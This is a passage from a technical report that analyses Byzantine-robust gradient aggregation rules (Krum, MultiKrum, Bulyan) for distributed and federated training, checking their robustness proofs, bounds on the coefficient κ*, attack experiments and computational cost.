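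Another difficulty is the factor η, which sets how much longer the true gradient must be than a worker's typical error. The sketch assumes that η shrinks as gradients leave the list, but this is true only while many remain. With 100 workers and f = 10, η starts at 20.8 and has risen to 38.1 by the 77th pick, when 24 gradients are left.

Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the version that scores once is resilient. The *Supplementary proofs* to *AGGREGATHOR* claim to prove that it is for n ≥ 2f + 3 and any m up to n − f − 2. The argument is that if each chosen gradient lies in a cone around the true gradient, then so does their average, because a cone that extends less than 90 degrees either side of its axis is convex.

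To prove that the chosen gradients lie in the cone, Damaskinos and colleagues take the one with the worst score and repeat the proof for Krum. That proof requires the chosen gradient's score to be no higher than any honest gradient's, but the worst of m chosen gradients can score higher than some honest ones. In the seven-worker example with m = 3, the worst chosen gradient is 1.3, with a score of 0.22, while the honest gradients 1.0 and 1.1 have scores of 0.19 and 0.21. If the worst chosen gradient is Byzantine, at least three honest gradients remain unchosen, with scores at least as high. A proof could use those, but they are the honest gradients with the highest scores, so the bound would be weaker.

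The proof also treats MultiKrum's output as this one gradient instead of an average of m gradients. It uses m for both the number of neighbours in a score and the number of chosen gradients. These are equal only when m = n − f − 2, so the argument does not cover smaller values of m, even though the theorem includes them.

The value of η also differs between the theorem and its proof. The theorem divides one term by m, while the proof's final expression divides it by n − 2f − 2. With 100 workers, f = 40 and m = 58, the theorem gives η ≈ 59 and the proof gives η ≈ 104, the same value as Krum's.

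These gaps leave the theorem unproved but do not make it false. A later definition of robustness leads to a simpler proof.

### The robustness coefficient κ*

(α, f)-Byzantine resilience depends on the distribution of the honest gradients, which a server does not know. *Fixing by Mixing* introduced a criterion that depends only on the aggregation rule. Take any n gradients, and call any n − f of them honest. With V̄ and v again standing for the mean and variance of the honest gradients, a rule F is (f, κ)-robust if

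‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² ≤ κ · v

for every choice of gradients and every choice of which ones are honest. There are no random draws and no true gradient in this definition.

A rule that satisfies the inequality for κ = 3 also satisfies it for κ = 10, so quoting some valid κ does not describe a rule uniquely. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works. Equivalently, it is the largest ratio that an attacker can achieve:

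κ* = the supremum of ‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄‖² / v over all gradients and all choices of the honest ones

In the seven-worker example, v is 0.0904. When the Byzantine workers copy 1.6, Krum's squared error is 0.46² = 0.2116, or 2.3 times v. MultiKrum with m = 5 has a squared error of about 0.058, or 0.64 times v. These ratios come from one attack on one set of gradients, so each is only a lower bound on the κ* of its rule.

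No rule can have a κ* below f/(n − 2f). Suppose n − f workers send 0 and f workers send 1. If the workers sending 0 are the honest ones, the honest variance is zero, so a rule with finite κ* must return 0. The rule must also return 0 if the workers sending 1 are honest and f of those sending 0 are Byzantine, because it receives the same gradients. The honest mean is then f/(n − f), and dividing the squared error by the honest variance gives f/(n − 2f). With 100 workers and f = 10, the bound is 0.125.

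The coefficient matters for training because it determines how much error remains after many rounds. *Fixing by Mixing* considers workers that compute exact gradients on their own data, with an honest variance of at most G². The gradient of the average honest loss changes by at most L times the distance the model moves. The server trains for T rounds with learning rate 1/L and keeps the model from the round with the shortest aggregated gradient. At that model, the squared length of the honest gradient is at most

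4κG² + 4L · (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / T

More training shrinks only the second term, so a rule with half the κ has half the guaranteed limit on the remaining error.

### The upper bound of 2026

Bareilles and colleagues proved in February 2026 that MultiKrum has a finite κ* for every m from 1 to n − f, provided n > 2f. They define the score s(i) as the average squared distance from Vᵢ to the n − f gradients closest to it, including Vᵢ itself.

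This score differs slightly from the 2017 one. Bareilles and colleagues treat the two as the same apart from a constant, but their version compares Vᵢ with n − f − 1 other gradients, while the original compares it with n − f − 2. The difference matters little, because the same argument covers the original score if the denominator n − 2f in the results below becomes n − 2f − 1.

The proof starts like the earlier argument comparing Krum's winner with V̄. Now that each score is itself an average, the honest gradients' scores again average at most 2v. MultiKrum selects the m gradients with the lowest scores among all gradients. Since m is no larger than the number of honest gradients, the selected gradients' scores also average at most 2v.

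Next, the proof shows that a gradient Vᵢ with a low score is close to V̄, again by way of its honest neighbours, of which there are now at least n − 2f. The argument for Krum multiplied both squared distances by two. Using 1 + a and 1 + 1/a instead, for any positive number a, gives

‖Vᵢ − V̄‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · [ (1 + a) · s(i) + (1 + 1/a) · v ]

The proof then averages over the m chosen gradients and replaces their average score with 2v. The bracket becomes (3 + 2a + 1/a) · v, which is smallest when a = 1/√2. The squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors, so for every m

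κ* ≤ (3 + 2√2) · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

The constant is about 5.83. Choosing a = 1 gives back the earlier constant of 6.

So far the bound is the same for Krum and MultiKrum, because it doesn't use the fact that errors can shrink when gradients are averaged. To include this, the proof splits the error of the average into the part due to the chosen honest gradients and the part due to Byzantine ones. The honest part has length at most √((n − f)/m) · √v. For the Byzantine part, at most f of the m chosen gradients contribute, each with weight 1/m, and the previous step limits how far from V̄ they can be. Adding the two lengths and squaring the sum gives, for m ≥ f,

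κ* ≤ (n − f)/m · [ 1 + √(f/(n − 2f)) · (√2 + √(f/m)) ]²

The final bound is the smaller of the two bounds. With 100 workers and f = 10, the first bound, 6.56, is smaller up to m = 38. After that the second is smaller, and it falls to 4.95 at m = 50 and 2.62 at m = 90. When f is a tiny share of n, the final bound starts to fall at m ≈ 0.17n.

The long flat stretch comes from the proof, and MultiKrum's true κ* may not be constant there. But the example with copies of 1.6 shows why a small m may not help, since a few identical Byzantine gradients can make up most of the m chosen gradients.

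### Does MultiKrum have the smaller worst case?

An upper bound only limits how badly a rule can perform, so Bareilles and colleagues constructed misleading gradients for each rule to find out how badly it actually performs.

Suppose Krum runs with 100 workers and f = 10, and that 49 workers send 1 and 51 send 0, with ten of the zeros Byzantine. The honest workers then sent 49 ones and 41 zeros, so their mean is 0.54. Krum returns 0 because the zeros slightly outnumber the ones, and its squared error is 1.20 times the honest variance. The earlier lower bound for Krum was only 0.125 times the variance, which holds for any aggregation rule, and *Fixing by Mixing* had called its analysis tight.

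Suppose MultiKrum runs with m = 90, and ten honest workers send −1, 80 honest workers send 0, and ten Byzantine workers send a number just below 1. MultiKrum selects the 80 zeros and then the ten Byzantine gradients, which are slightly closer to the zeros than the honest −1s are. The output is about 1/9 and the honest mean is −1/9, so the squared error is about half the honest variance.

| Rule, with n = 100 and f = 10 | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
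|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum, m = 90 | 0.50 | 2.62 |

Both of MultiKrum's bounds on κ* are lower than Krum's, but the intervals overlap between 1.20 and 2.62, so Krum's κ* could be 1.3 and MultiKrum's 2.5. Bareilles and colleagues correctly write that MultiKrum's bounds are better in realistic cases, but better bounds do not prove that the rule itself is better.

The upper bound for m = 90 can be lower, however, because the proof overestimates the honest gradients' contribution to the error. It allows all the chosen honest gradients to deviate from V̄ in the same direction. The deviations of all the honest gradients from their mean sum to zero, so the sum over the chosen ones is the negative of the sum over the ones MultiKrum left out. When m = n − f, MultiKrum leaves out an honest gradient only if it chooses a Byzantine one instead, so it leaves out at most f.

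With 100 workers and f = 10, this reduces the honest part from √v to √(10/90) · √v, a third as much. The Byzantine part is still at most 0.62 · √v. Their sum squared is 0.90v, so κ* is at most 0.90. For m = n − f in general,

κ* ≤ [ √(f/(n − f)) + √(f/(n − 2f)) · (√2 + √(f/(n − f))) ]²

Krum's κ* is at least 1.20, so MultiKrum with m = 90 has the smaller worst case here. This is also true with the original 2017 score, for which the new upper bound is 0.91. With 100 workers, the two rules' intervals do not overlap for any f from 1 to 12. They overlap from f = 13, so we can no longer tell from these bounds which rule has the smaller worst case.

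The new bound and the universal limit f/(n − 2f) both shrink roughly in proportion to f/n when f is small, but Krum's κ* does not. With 1,000 workers and f = 10, MultiKrum with m = 990 has a κ* of at most about 0.064, while Krum's is at least 1.02. If nearly all workers are honest, an average of nearly all the gradients has to be close to the honest mean, but a single gradient can still be as far from that mean as a typical honest gradient is.

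A rule with a smaller κ* does not necessarily do better on a particular set of gradients. In the example where both Byzantine workers send 1.9, which is not the worst possible attack, MultiKrum does worse than Krum.

### Which proof came first

In their 2026 abstract, Bareilles and colleagues claim the first proof that MultiKrum is robust, writing that "no theoretical guarantees were available until now". Damaskinos and colleagues had said seven years earlier, in *AGGREGATHOR*, that they proved its resilience. El Mhamdi is an author of both papers, and the 2026 paper cites *AGGREGATHOR* as evidence that practitioners prefer MultiKrum.

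The two theorems concern different properties, so both can be true. The 2019 theorem describes the expected output when honest gradients are independent draws with the same mean, and it applies only where the true gradient is long enough compared with the noise. The 2026 theorem holds for every set of gradients and compares the output with the honest mean. The papers conflict only over whether MultiKrum already had a theoretical guarantee before the 2026 theorem. A valid proof of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience would count as one, but the 2019 proof has gaps, so it does not refute the later claim that there was none.

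The newer theorem actually supplies what the older proof lacks. Averaging over the honest workers' random draws, as before with Krum, gives

‖E MultiKrum − g‖² ≤ κ* · dσ²

The first condition of (α, f)-Byzantine resilience then holds whenever √κ* · √d·σ < ‖g‖. The second condition, on the moments, holds because the distance from the output to V̄ is at most a constant times the sum of the honest gradients' lengths. With 100 workers, f = 40 and m = 58, √κ* is at most about 4.3 for the original score. The corresponding factor was 59 in the 2019 theorem and 104 in its proof.

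An earlier result also weakens the claim to be first. In 2022, Farhadkhani and colleagues defined (f, λ)-resilient averaging, which requires the distance from the output to V̄ to be at most λ times the diameter of the honest group. In their appendix, they analyse Multi-Krum*, a variant of MultiKrum that can average up to n − f gradients.

Any rule with a finite λ also has a finite κ*. If two honest gradients are a distance D apart, their squared distances from V̄ add up to at least D²/2, so the honest variance is at least D²/(2(n − f)). It follows that

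κ* ≤ 2(n − f) · λ²

The 2026 definition calls a rule robust if its κ* is finite, so the 2022 result already implied that this variant is robust, but with a very weak bound. For the single-gradient version, Krum*, with 100 workers and f = 10, Farhadkhani and colleagues obtain λ = 2.06, which converts to a κ* of at most 764, compared with 6.56 for Krum in the 2026 paper. The diameter depends on the two most distant honest gradients, so one unusual worker can make it large even when the variance is small. Bareilles and colleagues gave MultiKrum its first useful bound on κ*.

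### Krum and MultiKrum under attack

The experiments in the 2026 paper plot the theoretical bounds and do not train any models. For evidence from training, Bareilles and colleagues cite the original Krum paper and three papers from 2025, and report that in all four, MultiKrum was more robust than Krum and trained models faster. Most of the recent comparisons come from federated learning, where the workers are called clients and usually train for a while on their own data before sending a model update.

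*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) compared six defences against three kinds of attack on MNIST, over 50 rounds with ten clients, half of them malicious. In the label-flipping attack, where malicious clients train on images with wrong labels, the accuracy of both Krum and MultiKrum fluctuated sharply from round to round.

Neither rule could have a guarantee in this test, because no rule can have a finite κ* when half the workers are Byzantine. If the server sets f = 5, each score counts only three neighbours, while there are four other malicious clients for each malicious client to be close to. A tight malicious group can then get lower scores than the honest clients. The instability shows what happens when there are too many attackers, but it is weak evidence of how the rules compare when f is small enough for the theory to apply.

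*Bypassing Krum* (2026) tested Krum and MultiKrum against three attacks that aimed to plant a backdoor, which makes a model behave wrongly on inputs the attacker chooses. The model's ordinary accuracy was higher with MultiKrum under all three attacks, but one attack succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time against MultiKrum and 76 per cent against Krum. This may be because a malicious update has to rank first to get past Krum but only among the best m to get past MultiKrum. Averaging reduces that update's weight, which protects ordinary accuracy, but even a small weight may be enough for a backdoor if the update is selected round after round.

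## Bulyan, 2018: filtering each coordinate after filtering whole gradients

Krum and MultiKrum select gradients by their distances to other gradients. El Mhamdi and colleagues showed in 2018 that this lets a Byzantine worker introduce a very large error in a single coordinate, and that the possible error grows with the number of parameters. To fix this, they proposed Bulyan, which first selects whole gradients and then filters the selected values in each coordinate. The name refers to Julian, count of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire.

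### Why a distance can hide a large error

The server cannot tell from the distance between two gradients whether they differ slightly in every coordinate or greatly in one. Damaskinos and colleagues illustrate this with a cube. A square with sides of length 1 has a diagonal of √2, a cube has one of √3, and the equivalent shape in d dimensions has one of √d. Two gradients that differ by 1 in each of a million coordinates are therefore 1,000 apart, the same distance as two gradients that differ by 1,000 in one coordinate and agree in all the others.

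If honest gradients have an error of standard deviation σ in each coordinate, the squared distance between two of them is about 2dσ². A gradient that matches the true one except in one coordinate, where it is wrong by γ, has a squared distance of only about dσ² + γ² to an honest gradient. As long as γ is below √d·σ, this gradient is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other.

The room for error in that coordinate is 10σ with 100 parameters, about 283σ with 80,000, and 1,000σ with a million. If the noise is normally distributed, an honest worker's value is rarely wrong by more than 3σ or 4σ. Krum can leave even more room, because Byzantine gradients that agree with one another lower each other's scores. El Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that the room is of order √f·√d·σ when n = 2f + 3, the fewest workers that Krum allows.

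This is consistent with the guarantees for Krum and MultiKrum. An error of √d·σ in one coordinate is no larger than the total error of a typical honest gradient, so a bound on the length of the whole error allows it. Training can still converge, in the sense that the gradient shrinks to zero, but the loss function of a neural network has many flat regions, and the model is poor in some of them. Small errors in every coordinate do little harm to SGD and can even help it leave a bad region. A very large error in one coordinate can push the parameters to places that ordinary training rarely reaches.

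Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. If the server adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, the error a gradient can hide in one coordinate grows faster, in proportion to d. Higher powers slow this growth, and if the server uses only the largest difference between two gradients, the hidden error no longer grows like a power of d. But then a gradient can be wrong by that largest difference in every coordinate without appearing any farther away.

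### The algorithm

In each round, Bulyan takes the n gradients and does the following:

1. It runs Krum on the gradients still on the list and moves the winner to a separate selection.
2. It repeats this until the selection holds θ = n − 2f gradients.
3. In each coordinate, it finds the median of the θ selected values.
4. It averages the β = θ − 2f values closest to that median. The average becomes the output's value in that coordinate.

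In the first two steps, the server rescores the remaining gradients after each removal, whereas MultiKrum scores all the gradients once. The server could replace Krum with another rule, such as the medoid or Brute. If that rule returns a vector that no worker sent, the server selects the gradient closest to it.

The last two steps resemble the coordinate-wise trimmed mean, except that Bulyan drops the 2f values farthest from the median, whichever side they are on. A value that is wrong by 1,000σ in one coordinate may get through the first two steps as part of an otherwise ordinary gradient. The server drops it in the fourth step because it is far from the median.

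### How many gradients to select

At most f of the selected gradients can be Byzantine, so the median in each coordinate lies between two honest values if the selection contains at least 2f + 1 gradients. Bulyan selects θ = n − 2f gradients, so n ≥ 4f + 1 would be enough to meet this condition. El Mhamdi and colleagues require n ≥ 4f + 3 because Krum needs at least 2f + 3 candidates each time it runs.

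They claim in the main text that every selection has that many candidates, but their proof of a later corollary gives the minimum as 2f + 2. Both numbers are wrong, because the server removes n − 2f − 1 gradients before its last selection, leaving only 2f + 1. The second-to-last selection has 2f + 2, which is also too few.

The server can fix this by stopping two selections earlier:

| | 2018 version | Later version |
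|---|---|---|
| Gradients selected | n − 2f | n − 2f − 2 |
| Candidates at the last selection | 2f + 1 | 2f + 3 |
| Values averaged in each coordinate | n − 4f | n − 4f − 2 |
| Selected and averaged, n = 7 and f = 1 | 5 and 3 | 3 and 1 |
| Selected and averaged, n = 39 and f = 9 | 21 and 3 | 19 and 1 |

The later version also explains the required number of workers. The server averages n − 4f − 2 values in each coordinate, and this number is at least 1 exactly when n ≥ 4f + 3. With the minimum number of workers, Bulyan averages only one value in each coordinate, so it returns the coordinate-wise median of the selected gradients.

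Damaskinos and colleagues adopted the limit of n − 2f − 2 in 2019, although parts of their text and proof still refer to n − 2f repetitions. Guerraoui and colleagues, whose group includes two of Bulyan's three inventors, select n − 2f − 2 gradients and average n − 4f − 2 values. Their wording is confusing, though, because they say the server discards the highest-scoring gradient each time, which would leave 2f + 2 gradients after n − 2f − 2 repetitions. The 2018 numbers are still in use, for example in *FedGraM* (2025).

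The missing candidates matter more for the proof than for the defence. With only 2f + 1 candidates, identical Byzantine gradients can be selected whatever their values. But the coordinate step is meant to tolerate up to f Byzantine gradients among those selected, and it does not depend on how they were selected.

Some papers use the name "Bulyan" for a different rule. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) describes Bulyan as the average of the m updates with the lowest Krum scores, which is MultiKrum. Results for "Bulyan" in such a paper are not evidence about filtering by coordinate.

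### An example with seven workers

Suppose n = 7 and f = 1, and the model has two parameters. Workers 1 to 6 are honest and worker 7 is Byzantine. The table gives each gradient's Krum score in the first three selections, which are calculated using four, three and two neighbours respectively.

| Worker | Gradient | First selection | Second selection | Third selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 4) | 187 | 129 | 109 |
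| 2 | (6, 4) | 88 | 63 | 58 |
| 3 | (7, 6) | 71 | **61** | |
| 4 | (13, 6) | 75 | 65 | **29** |
| 5 | (13, 4) | 91 | 73 | 33 |
| 6 | (18, 6) | 240 | 175 | 54 |
| 7 (Byzantine) | (10, 7) | **63** | | |

The honest mean is (10, 5). Krum on its own would return worker 7's Byzantine gradient, (10, 7), although 7 is higher than every honest value in the second coordinate. The honest workers disagree widely in the first coordinate, where worker 7 sent exactly the honest mean. This reduces its distance to the other gradients by more than its error in the second coordinate increases it.

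The later version of Bulyan stops after selecting three gradients, (10, 7), (7, 6) and (13, 6). The medians are 10 and 6, so it returns (10, 6). The selection still includes the Byzantine gradient, but its second value affects the result only by counting as one of the high values.

The 2018 version makes two more selections. In the fourth, each score counts only one neighbour, and workers 1 and 2 tie because each is the other's nearest neighbour. Krum takes worker 1, which has the smaller identifier. In the fifth, three gradients remain and the scores count no neighbours, so every score is zero and Krum takes worker 2, which has the smallest identifier of the three.

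The selected values in the first coordinate are 3, 6, 7, 10 and 13. The median is 7, and the three values closest to it, 6, 7 and 10, average 7.67. In the second coordinate, the values are 4, 4, 6, 6 and 7. The median is 6, and the three closest values, 6, 6 and 7, average 6.33. The output is therefore (7.67, 6.33). It is farther from the honest mean than Krum's output, mainly because the last two selections depended on identifiers and happened to add two gradients with low first values.

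### The bound for each coordinate

El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that in any coordinate, Bulyan's output differs from an honest gradient by O(σ/√d) on average, meaning at most some constant times σ/√d. Their σ is the typical error of a whole gradient. This report uses σ for the error in one coordinate and S = √d·σ for the error of the whole gradient, so their bound becomes O(S/√d).

Bulyan leaves an attacker less room than the older rules by a factor of √d, or 1,000 for a model with a million parameters. The paper's abstract gives the room as at least order √d for the older rules and order 1/√d for Bulyan, but the two figures have different units, so their ratio, d, overstates the improvement. The first is in units of σ and the second is in units of S, which equals √d times σ. Measured in the same units, the older rules leave room of S and Bulyan leaves S/√d.

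The bound also does not imply that larger models are safer. If the noise in each coordinate stays the same as the model grows, S grows like √d, so S/√d stays constant. Damaskinos and colleagues define "strong Byzantine resilience" as staying within order 1/√d of some honest gradient in every coordinate. In their notation, though, a gradient's total variance is dσ², so the argument for Bulyan gives a distance of order σ, which does not shrink as d grows.

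The 2018 proof has four steps:

- At most f selected gradients are Byzantine, so the median in each coordinate lies between two honest values.
- Every value that the server averages also lies between two honest values, because on each side of the median at least f selected values are farther away.
- The output therefore differs from any honest value by no more than some pair of honest values differ from each other.
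- Two honest gradients are O(S) apart as whole vectors. Dividing by √d gives the difference in one coordinate.

The second step is wrong because the 2f values the server drops can all be on the same side. In the seven-worker example, the 2018 version dropped both 4s and kept the Byzantine 7, and the result, 6.33, was above every honest value.

A weaker statement is true and is enough. Let R be the gap between the largest and smallest honest values in the coordinate, and suppose the server averages a Byzantine value. The server has then dropped 2f values at least as far from the median as that one. At most f − 1 of them are Byzantine, so at least one is honest. The median lies between two honest values, so every honest value is within R of it. The averaged Byzantine value is at least as close to the median as the dropped honest one, so it is also within R. The output is therefore within R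 of the median and within 2R of every honest value.

This argument holds for any selection of at least 2f + 1 gradients, including the faulty last selections of the 2018 version. If the server averages only one value, the output is the median, which always lies within the range of the honest values.

R is larger than the difference between two honest workers picked in advance. The original proof treats the honest workers in its third step as if they were picked in advance, although which workers they are depends on the random gradients. Krum's proof had the same problem with the winner's neighbours. For 30 honest workers with normally distributed noise, R averages about 4.1σ, so the output is on average within about 8.2σ of any honest value. For some other noise distributions, this multiple of σ can grow like the square root of the number of workers, but it does not depend on d, so Bulyan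 does remove the √d weakness.

The fourth step assumes that the noise is about equally large in every coordinate. The paper's only support for this is a remark that gradients in its experiments differed slightly in each coordinate. Suppose a model has d = 10,000 parameters and S = 100. If every coordinate is equally noisy, each has a standard deviation of S/√d = 1, as the bound implies. If only 100 coordinates are noisy, each of those has a standard deviation of 10, and honest workers differ there by ten times S/√d.

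The argument with R doesn't need this assumption. It bounds the error in each coordinate by how much honest workers disagree in that coordinate. This is less tidy than a single formula for all coordinates but probably more useful, because the more closely honest workers agree on a parameter, the better it is protected.

### Errors in many coordinates at once

Errors of order σ in each coordinate can still add up to a large overall error. If the output is wrong by σ/2 in each of a million coordinates, the overall error has length 500σ, half the error of a typical honest gradient. In general, an error of cσ in every coordinate has length cS. Honest errors of this length mostly cancel out over many rounds, but errors that always point the same way accumulate. García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) note in *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise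 aggregation and cosine distance* that later work found that small changes spread over many coordinates can defeat Krum and the rules derived from it, including Bulyan.

Bulyan's guarantee for the whole gradient adds little. El Mhamdi and colleagues argue that Bulyan is (α, f)-Byzantine resilient because Krum is, relying on the same cone argument that Damaskinos and colleagues later used for MultiKrum. That argument applies to averages of whole gradients, but Bulyan's output is not such an average because it combines different workers' values in different coordinates.

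For example, suppose the server selects three gradients with errors (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Each error has length √2. The median error is 1 in every coordinate, so the output's error has length √3, more than that of any selected gradient.

The damage is limited when the server returns the median. If the median in some coordinate is too high by 1, at least half the selected values are too high by 1 or more. The squared error of the whole output is therefore at most twice the average squared error of the selected gradients. In their proof, El Mhamdi and colleagues also mistakenly treat the repeated selections as independent random draws, as does the 2017 sketch for repeated Krum. Even if the proof were sound, it would give Bulyan only the guarantee that Krum already has. Guerraoui and colleagues accordingly list the same condition for both rules, with the same factor η.

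### The attack experiments of 2018

El Mhamdi and colleagues first tested the older rules against Byzantine gradients with a large error in one coordinate. They trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on MNIST and a convolutional network with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. For comparison, they trained each network by averaging only the honest gradients. Each of their "epochs" is a single update of the model, called a round here.

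| Data set | Rule | Honest workers | Byzantine workers | Images per mini-batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Krum and medoid | 30 | 27 | 83 |
| MNIST | Brute | 6 | 5 | 256 |
| CIFAR-10 | Krum and medoid | 21 | 18 | 128 |
| CIFAR-10 | Brute | 6 | 5 | 256 |

On MNIST, the attack lasted for only the first 50 rounds, but the models trained with Krum and the medoid were still ineffective 950 rounds later. This supports the claim that a brief attack can move a model to a region that SGD does not leave. On CIFAR-10, the attack continued throughout. Krum's accuracy after 1,000 rounds was 33 per cent lower than without the attack, and the medoid produced no useful model.

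Brute kept its accuracy in both tests, but it had an advantage because its workers used mini-batches two to three times as large. Larger batches reduce the noise in the gradients, which leaves an attacker less room to hide an error. In a further CIFAR-10 test, El Mhamdi and colleagues raised the initial learning rate from 0.1 to 0.5, and Brute failed too. All the older rules also failed on MNIST when the server measured distance by the largest coordinate difference and the attack exploited that choice.

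The tests of Bulyan used 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers on both data sets, the most Byzantine workers Bulyan allows for n = 39. Brute was impractical here because the server would have had to compare about 212 million groups in every round.

On MNIST with an initial learning rate of 1, Krum and the medoid failed again, although the share of Byzantine workers had dropped from 47 to 23 per cent. Both rules withstood the attack when the learning rate was lowered to 0.2, but training became needlessly slow. Bulyan reached the same accuracy as averaging only the honest gradients. On CIFAR-10, Bulyan again matched that average, while the attack affected both Krum and the medoid.

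These results are good evidence that the coordinate step fixes the weakness it was designed for. The server keeps only the values closest to the median, which removes a large error in one coordinate. The experiments did not test small errors in many coordinates, which the step removes much less reliably. They also did not include MultiKrum, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from using several gradients instead of one.

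Damaskinos and colleagues argue that many systems can do without Bulyan. They estimate that, with 100 workers and a billion parameters, an attacker would need about 10²⁰ operations per round to find a gradient that is harmful enough to matter but close enough for MultiKrum to select. MultiKrum would then be enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They assume that the attacker needs a precision of one part in a billion. This is doubtful, because an attacker can change a single coordinate so much and still have the gradient selected that a harmful gradient does not have to be exact.

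### Running Krum on one layer at a time

Another way to deal with high dimension is to change which coordinates the distance covers. *Dim-Krum* (2022) measures it only over the small share of coordinates in which two gradients differ most. García-Márquez and colleagues instead split each gradient by neural network layer. The server runs Krum separately on each layer and joins the selected pieces, which may come from different workers.

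One reason is that layers differ in size. In one of their networks, the first dense layer has 1.6 million parameters and the first convolutional layer only about 600. Krum's usual distance therefore depends almost entirely on the dense layer, so Krum can select a gradient that is poor for the convolutional layer. When Krum runs on the convolutional layer alone, the possible error in one of its coordinates falls from about 1,265σ to about 24σ. Running Krum on the dense layer alone hardly changes the possible error there.

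García-Márquez and colleagues also claim a tighter bound on the angle α between Krum's expected output and the true gradient. They argue that sin α is proportional to the square root of the dimension, so smaller pieces give smaller angles. But sin α is also inversely proportional to the length of the true gradient, and a piece of the gradient is shorter than the whole. If the server splits a gradient into two halves with equal noise and equal length, the square root of the dimension and the length both shrink by a factor of √2, so the angle stays the same. With unequal layers, at least one layer has an angle bound no better than the original. Their proof uses the largest angle of any layer, so it cannot give a tighter bound than the usual analysis of Krum.

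Running Krum separately on each layer keeps the guarantee for the whole gradient and adds one for each layer. The squared errors of the layers add up to the squared error of the whole gradient, and the variances of the layers add up to its variance. So if Krum's squared error is at most κ times the honest variance in each layer, it is also at most κ times the honest variance overall.

The experiments used federated learning, and in the attack tests malicious clients trained on images with random labels. Two of the six data sets give each client images from a single source, so honest clients differ from one another. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, averaged over the last ten rounds.

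| Data set | Krum, no attack | Krum by layer, no attack | Krum, attack | Krum by layer, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4 | 86.5 | 83.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA-S (faces) | 91.3 | 92.0 | 91.4 | 91.7 |
| CelebA-S, one celebrity per client | 72.4 | 71.2 | 72.3 | 84.1 |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 98.4 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.7 |
| EMNIST, one writer per client | 89.9 | 92.3 | 90.3 | 92.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 85.2 | 87.0 | 84.9 | 86.5 |

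Running Krum by layer improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 comparisons, usually by less than 3 percentage points. The attack barely affected ordinary Krum, and most of the gains were about as large without the attack, so they probably come from choosing better honest updates for each layer rather than from resisting the attack. Random labels produce nearly random updates, which do not exploit the √d weakness, so the experiments do not show how well the method protects against gradients that do.

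The paper's largest gains come from a second change, in which the server shortens long updates to the median length and compares updates by direction instead of Euclidean distance. With both changes and no attack, Krum's accuracy on the CelebA-S data, split by celebrity, rose from 72.4 to 88.5 per cent. Comparing directions alone gave 87.0 per cent.

García-Márquez and colleagues also tested a rule they call Bulyan, but in their experiments it averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, which is MultiKrum with m = 5. Running this rule on each layer separately did not change its CIFAR-10 accuracy of 82.8 per cent without an attack. On the CelebA-S data split by celebrity, it lowered accuracy from 81.0 to 78.9 per cent without an attack and from 82.9 to 75.7 per cent with one.

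## The cost of comparing every pair of gradients, from 2017 to now

In synchronous training, the workers wait while the server aggregates their gradients, so any time the server spends comparing gradients lengthens the round. Krum, MultiKrum and Bulyan all compute the distance between every pair of gradients.

### Counting the operations

To compute one squared distance, the server subtracts, squares and adds once for each of the d coordinates, which takes about 3d operations. Computing all n(n − 1)/2 pairs takes about 1.5n(n − 1)d operations. The server then sorts each gradient's n − 1 distances, which takes about n log n comparisons per gradient, and adds up the smallest n − f − 2.

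The total running time is O(n²(d + log n)), as Blanchard and colleagues derived in their preprint. They count each pair twice and include each gradient's zero distance to itself, which changes only the constant. Searching for the tightest group would take far longer, because the number of groups can grow exponentially.

For 100 workers, a billion parameters and f = 10, the counts are:

| Step | Operations |
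|---|---|
| Distances for 4,950 pairs | 1.5 × 10¹³ |
| Sorting the distances | about 66,000 |
| Adding up the scores | about 8,700 |
| For comparison, averaging all gradients | 10¹¹ |

Averaging n gradients with d coordinates each takes nd operations. Krum therefore takes 1.5(n − 1) times as many, or about 150 times as many with 100 workers.

### Does a large model make the difference disappear?

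In *AGGREGATHOR*, Damaskinos and colleagues state that MultiKrum and Bulyan require O(n²d) computation for n workers and d parameters, and call this "essentially the same" as averaging when d is much larger than n. But the ratio of that computation to averaging's doesn't depend on d. It is 27 for 19 workers and about 1,500 for 1,000 workers, and a large d only makes the sorting negligible.

The remark is true in a weaker sense, since both costs grow in proportion to d if the number of workers stays fixed. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension* (El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2019) describes the cost of a Bulyan variant as O(d), "like averaging", which leaves out a factor of n. It contrasts this with robust methods based on principal component analysis, whose cost grows at least as fast as d². For a billion parameters, d² is 10¹⁸, about 67,000 times Krum's count.

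A better defence of the pairwise rules is that the workers compute far more than the server. In a fully connected network, a gradient takes about six operations per parameter for each training example, two in the forward pass and four in the backward pass. A worker with B examples does about 6Bd operations, so Krum's count is about n²/(4B) times one worker's count. In a language model, B is roughly the number of tokens, or word fragments, that each worker processes per round. With 100 workers and 100,000 tokens each, a server as fast as one worker would compute the distances in 2.5 per cent of the time a worker spends on its gradient. With 1,000 workers, it would take 2.5 times as long as a worker.

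Comparing gradients takes an even smaller share of the total computation in convolutional networks, because they use each parameter at many positions in an image, which increases the workers' computation but not the server's.

### Getting the distances from one matrix product

The server does not have to subtract one gradient from another. The squared distance between two gradients also equals

‖Vᵢ − Vⱼ‖² = ‖Vᵢ‖² + ‖Vⱼ‖² − 2⟨Vᵢ, Vⱼ⟩

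If A is the matrix with one gradient per row, AAᵀ contains every inner product ⟨Vᵢ, Vⱼ⟩, with the squared lengths on its diagonal. AAᵀ is symmetric, so the server needs to compute only the diagonal and the entries above it. That takes n(n + 1)d operations, or about 10¹³ in the example, a third fewer than before.

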